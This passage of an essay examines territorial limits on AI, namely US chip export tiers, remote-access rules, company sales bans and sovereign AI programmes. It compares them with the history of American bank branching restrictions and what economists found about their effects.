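Congress has limited this kind of surveillance before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon began a research programme called Total Information Awareness, which aimed to find terrorists by searching combined government and commercial records. Congress cut off its funding in 2003 after a public outcry. But the same law allowed some of the tools to continue in classified foreign intelligence programmes, and journalists later found that several had moved to the NSA under new names.

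## Limits by country, and the record of American bank branching

Governments and companies also limit AI by place. The United States controls which countries can buy advanced chips, AI companies turn away customers from some countries, and dozens of governments want AI systems of their own. Chip controls and customer bans are mostly meant to keep power where it is, while national AI programmes are meant to spread it among countries.

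Nobody has measured whether dividing AI by territory disperses power. Economists have studied the question for banks, which American law confined to a single state, and sometimes a single office, for much of the twentieth century.

### The three-tier chip rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying the chips used to train and run advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) explains that eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy essentially as many as they wanted. Adversaries such as China could buy almost none, as before. Nearly all other countries, including India and many NATO members, fell into a middle tier, and each could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that if its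 government reached an agreement with Washington.

Large cloud companies could get blanket permission to build data centres in most countries if they kept most of their chips in the United States and allied countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the terms in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). An approved American company had to keep at least half of its export-controlled chips in the United States, and at least three-quarters in the United States and allied countries combined. It could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. A company with a million chips could therefore have placed 70,000 in India, more than the basic cap allowed all Indian buyers without special approval to import in total.

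The rule was meant to keep power in a few countries. The president's national security adviser said it "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". The safety reasons were serious, since advanced AI could help with weapons, hacking and mass surveillance. A middle-tier company that wanted a higher limit had to promise not to use the chips to violate human rights. But the rule placed no comparable limit on how much computing power one company could gather inside the United States.

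The rule might still have made American power over other countries less arbitrary, because published terms are more predictable than private bargaining. Before the rule, officials negotiated chip exports deal by deal. The Emirati company G42 got Nvidia chips only after months of talks, during which it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. But published terms change little by the stricter republican standard, because the countries in the middle tier had no say in them.

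Oracle called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea". The more serious objection was that middle-tier countries would buy chips from China instead. American officials replied that China was still importing and smuggling chips for its own use and so had few to sell.

### From where the chips are to who uses them

After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration formally repealed most of the rule eighteen months later.

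Meanwhile, it loosened the limits on China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license certain chips for China, and had them judge each application separately. The rule also capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number the seller shipped to American customers.

The government also began promoting AI exports through what the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) calls the "primary national gateway" for selling the technology abroad. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that this effort should serve American foreign policy, and warns against using it to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Restricting exports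 can preserve American influence, but so can promoting them, because a country that builds its hospitals and ministries around American AI will find it hard to stop using it.

A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent them in Malaysia and use them from Shanghai, which is a basic weakness of territorial limits on computing. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this weakness. BIS (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

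Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. The threshold equals the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

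The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, except for deals among preapproved companies. In the first five countries, a recipient with an American parent needs no licence as long as the supplier files reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't need. That gives another advantage to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already dominate cloud computing.

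The new rule may not survive a legal challenge in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously told companies that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, which Congress has not passed.

### Companies that turn customers away

AI companies' limits by country had the same weakness. Anthropic's terms had long barred customers in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled by companies from those countries, wherever it operates, including any firm they own more than 50 percent of, directly or indirectly. A Singapore software company with a Chinese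 majority owner lost access, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or work with the intelligence services. It also worried that they could use its models to train their own and then compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. The ban was therefore meant to keep power with one group of countries, and with companies that include Anthropic. Anthropic's security reasons may be sound, but they coincide with its commercial interest. If a Singaporean firm thinks Anthropic has misjudged it, the firm can only ask Anthropic to reconsider.

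Such bans can also create competitors. OpenAI does not offer its products in China either, and Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that their absence encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own models. Several of these are now the best models that anyone can download. This may be the most the bans have done to disperse power, though Anthropic intended the opposite.

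### Governments that want their own AI

American and Chinese companies control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. Other governments worry about depending on these companies. Access can end suddenly, as it did in June 2026 when an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. Many of these governments now want "sovereign" AI, meaning chips, data centres or models under national control. The number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025.

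Britain's official science advisers warned in October 2026 that the country could end up as a "high-value AI customer" with little influence over the technology. Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the advisers want Britain to keep buying the most advanced foreign systems while exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services. ITPro's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* reports that Britain has set up a £500 million fund to support domestic AI companies. That is roughly the daily average of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026.

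Europe as a whole faces a similar problem. GZERO Media cites an estimate that sovereignty in AI and cloud computing would cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years. That is about $60 billion a year, less than a third of Amazon's planned spending. More than 60 countries have published AI strategies, but only a handful have backed them with dedicated spending on computing, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026).

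A data centre on national soil may also give a government less control than it seems to. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports on Stanford University research into the "sovereign" products that Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI sell to governments. The buyers get more say over where their data is stored and whose law applies, but not over the underlying technology, so they often still depend on the vendors.

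Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a head office nor a factory is enough to give a government control. They divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from raw materials to finished models. Swiss-based companies are linked to nine of these, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four but has a domestic company in only one.

Full independence may be unnecessary if several countries each hold something the others need. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can produce the most advanced chips, but it needs optics from Germany and light sources from an American subsidiary. The El Financiero opinion article *La soberanía en materia de IA es una ilusión* concludes that the three countries control this chokepoint jointly and that none can exploit it alone. This resembles the four administrators who each had to agree before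 a leader could get an illegal file. The arrangement protects against one country running the industry alone, but any of the three could still do great damage by withholding its part.

Sovereign AI would spread power among governments, but it could concentrate power within a country. A national model used by the tax office, the police and the schools would free a government from foreign suppliers who might refuse an improper request. Citizens who mainly fear their own government might be safer with a foreign supplier that restricts how its model is used. The British advisers' idea of public governance could help if it puts someone outside the government in charge of the model.

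### Models that cross borders

Open-weight models weaken all these limits, because anyone can copy the model file across a border. The three-tier rule, which controlled exports of powerful closed models, accounted for this by exempting every open-weight model and any closed model less capable than the best open one. The November 2026 rule removed the control on models.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* both compared the hacking abilities of the two groups. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks they could complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Sebastian Raschka compared their scores on a general benchmark index.

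| Source | Date in 2026 | What it measured | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General benchmarks | About 3 months |

The true gap may be wider, because developers can tune models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

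A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. If the best closed model can finish a 40-hour task, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies that a model three months behind could finish a task of about 22 hours, and a model seven months behind one of about 10 hours. That is a serious handicap for a country that wants the world's best hacking tools, but it hardly matters for one that wants to run its tax office or watch its citizens.

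Open-weight models are also capable enough to be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, used published security fixes that had not yet been sent to Firefox users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Banning customers from particular countries cannot prevent such attacks.

Limits on chips still have some effect, because a downloaded model needs hardware to run. Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Few individuals have that many, but a ministry or a large company could afford them, and a setup of that size falls under the threshold in the American rule on rented computing. Training a new frontier model or running millions of agents takes far more chips. Chip controls can therefore slow a country's progress and limit how much AI it uses,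 but they don't keep it from having a capable model.

Governments that download a model also gain a kind of independence that most sovereign AI products don't provide, because the developer can't take the model back. They still depend on a developer, at present usually a Chinese company, to release the next one.

### Banks confined to a state

President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the national bank in 1832, partly because he thought the bank gave a few rich men too much power. After that, states chartered most banks and generally kept out banks from other states. Many states also allowed each bank only one office, a system known as unit banking.

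The McFadden Act of 1927 let federally chartered banks open branches in their home city if the state allowed its own banks to do so. In 1933 Congress let them open branches anywhere in their home state, on the same condition. Neither law allowed branches in other states.

Some owners got around the limit by forming a holding company that owned separate banks in several states. Each bank obeyed the law, but the same people controlled them all. Congress mostly closed this gap in 1956, when it barred holding companies from buying a bank in another state unless that state explicitly allowed it. This was the problem of four divided systems with one owner, and Congress had to restrict ownership to address it.

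The limits made banks fragile. A bank with one office in a wheat-growing county lent mostly to wheat farmers, so a bad harvest could ruin it. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, while Canada, where a few banks had branches across the country, had none. Branching limits in Illinois also left Continental Illinois, one of the country's biggest banks, with few local depositors, so it borrowed heavily from foreign investors and other institutions. They withdrew their money quickly when the bank got into trouble in 1984, and the government had to rescue it.

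In 1970 only twelve states allowed banks to open branches freely throughout the state. Most of the others removed their limits at different times over the next 25 years, typically starting by letting banks buy other banks and turn them into branches. In 1978 Maine became the first state to let out-of-state holding companies buy its banks, if their home states allowed the same in return, and by the early 1990s nearly every state had a similar law. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 allowed holding companies to buy banks in any state. From June 1997 it also let banks merge across state lines into a single network of branches, unless a state opted out.

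### Growth after the limits ended

Because the states acted at different times, economists could compare those that had removed their limits with those that had not yet. In *The Finance-Growth Nexus*, Jayaratne and Strahan (1996) made this comparison for limits on branching within a state, using 35 states that relaxed them between 1972 and the early 1990s. They controlled for lasting differences between states and for national booms and recessions.

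Income per person grew faster after a state relaxed its limits, by between 0.51 and 1.19 percentage points a year depending on the method. Added to growth of 2 percent a year, that would make incomes about 5 to 12 percent higher after a decade than they would otherwise have been. Banks did not lend noticeably more, but fewer of their loans went bad. Jayaratne and Strahan concluded that better lending had caused the faster growth, probably because well-run banks could now expand at the expense of badly run ones.

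That is a very large effect for a change in bank branching rules, and later work gives reasons to doubt its size. *Did State Bank Branching Deregulation Produce Large Growth Effects?* (Freeman, 2002) found that states tended to deregulate when their economies were unusually weak, so some of the growth may have been an ordinary recovery. *Evaluating the Real Effect of Bank Branching Deregulation* (Huang, 2008) compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, which are more alike than whole states, and found that growth clearly sped up in only 5 of the 23 cases. The evidence that banks made better loans is more convincing than the exact growth figures, but none of these studies suggests that the limits helped the economy.

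### Who defended the limits

If the limits had so little economic benefit, why did they last? Kroszner and Strahan (1999), in *What Drives Deregulation?*, looked for characteristics that predicted how long each state would wait to lift its branching limits. They used a hazard model, which medical researchers use to estimate a treatment's effect on how long patients survive.

States where small banks held a larger share of banking assets waited longer to lift their limits on branching, and a share one standard deviation higher was associated with a delay about 30 percent longer. States with many small companies, which rely on bank loans and would gain from competition among banks, acted sooner. Insurance companies also seem to have mattered, since states where banks could sell insurance acted later if their insurance industry was large relative to banking. The same interests helped explain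 how members of Congress voted on interstate branching in 1991.

The most effective defenders of the limits were small banks that did not want competition, although the public argument was that big banks were to be feared, and many people sincerely believed it. By the 1970s the small banks had less to defend, because cash machines, banking by post and money-market funds let customers move their savings without a branch nearby. Kroszner and Strahan think these changes help to explain why the limits ended when they did.

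A local lobby kept the territorial limits in place for a long time. The McFadden Act's barrier between states lasted 67 years, whereas the separation of local from long-distance telephone service after the breakup of AT&T lasted only twelve. Designers of a limit on AI might want some group to benefit from it and so defend it. The risk, as the banks show, is that the group may be defending its own monopoly.

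### National giants and local monopolies

The United States had more than 14,000 commercial banks in the mid-1980s and about 4,000 by 2024. *Bank Mergers and Banking Structure in the United States, 1980–98* (Rhoades, 2000) shows that the ten largest banking companies' share of the country's deposits rose from about a fifth to more than a third, so the people who had feared concentration were right on a national scale.

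Local concentration barely changed. The average Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, stayed at roughly 2,000 within metropolitan areas, equivalent to five equal banks. In rural counties it was above 4,000 both before and after most of the mergers, equivalent to fewer than two and a half equal banks. *Nationwide Branching and Its Impact on Market Structure, Quality, and Bank Performance* (Dick 2006) found the same pattern after the Riegle-Neal Act, when concentration increased greatly across regions but changed little within cities.

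National and local concentration can differ this much because many of the mergers joined banks that had never competed for the same customers. Suppose a country has fifty equal states, each with its own monopoly bank. Each bank has 2 percent of the national market, so the national index is 50 × 2² = 200, which looks very competitive, but the index in each state is 10,000 because customers there have only one bank to choose from. If the banks then merge into four, each with a quarter of the market in every state, the national index rises to 2,500 even though each customer can now choose among four banks.

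A territorial limit can therefore prevent a national giant while protecting local monopolies. Which is worse depends on the kind of power involved. A farmer who needs a loan will probably worry most about having only one bank in the county, while a government that has to rescue the largest banks in a crisis has more reason to worry about national giants. In October 2008 the US Treasury committed $125 billion to nine large financial companies because it feared their failure would harm the economy.

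Lifting a territorial limit does not by itself bring local competition. Regulators reviewed bank mergers market by market and often made the merging banks sell branches where they overlapped, which is one reason local concentration stayed flat. The Riegle-Neal Act also generally barred a bank from buying another across state lines if the combined company would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. That cap did not cover growth without mergers or purchases of failing banks. JPMorgan Chase was already over the cap when regulators let it buy the failed First Republic Bank in 2023.

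### Where banks and AI differ

Territory mattered much more for banks than it does for AI. In 1950 most people needed a bank within travelling distance, so a state could keep out a New York bank by refusing it a branch. AI has always been like banking after the cash machine, when customers depended less on a nearby branch. A customer can reach a model on another continent in a fraction of a second, or download one and run it at home, which is why American chip rules and Anthropic's terms now depend partly on who owns the customer.

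Dividing AI by territory would also cost more than dividing banking did. A small-town bank needed only a building, a vault and some staff, and thousands of them could be profitable. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars, however few customers it serves. If fifty countries each insisted on having their own, most would probably get an inferior model or a foreign one rebranded as national. Downloadable models reduce this problem as long as someone keeps releasing good ones.

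Congress could remove the American states' barriers to bank branching once it thought the barriers did more harm than good. Nobody has that authority over countries, so territorial limits on AI could last longer than those on banks. For the same reason, no outside regulator could break up a national AI monopoly or make a government admit foreign competitors.

A local monopoly is also more dangerous in AI than in banking. The only bank in a county could overcharge borrowers or refuse them credit, but it had no army, and borrowers could move to another county or complain to the state. If one company supplied all the AI in a country and answered to its government, the same few people could control the censors, the police software and eventually the robot soldiers. Having 190 such countries would protect the world from a single ruler but do little to protect the people in each country.
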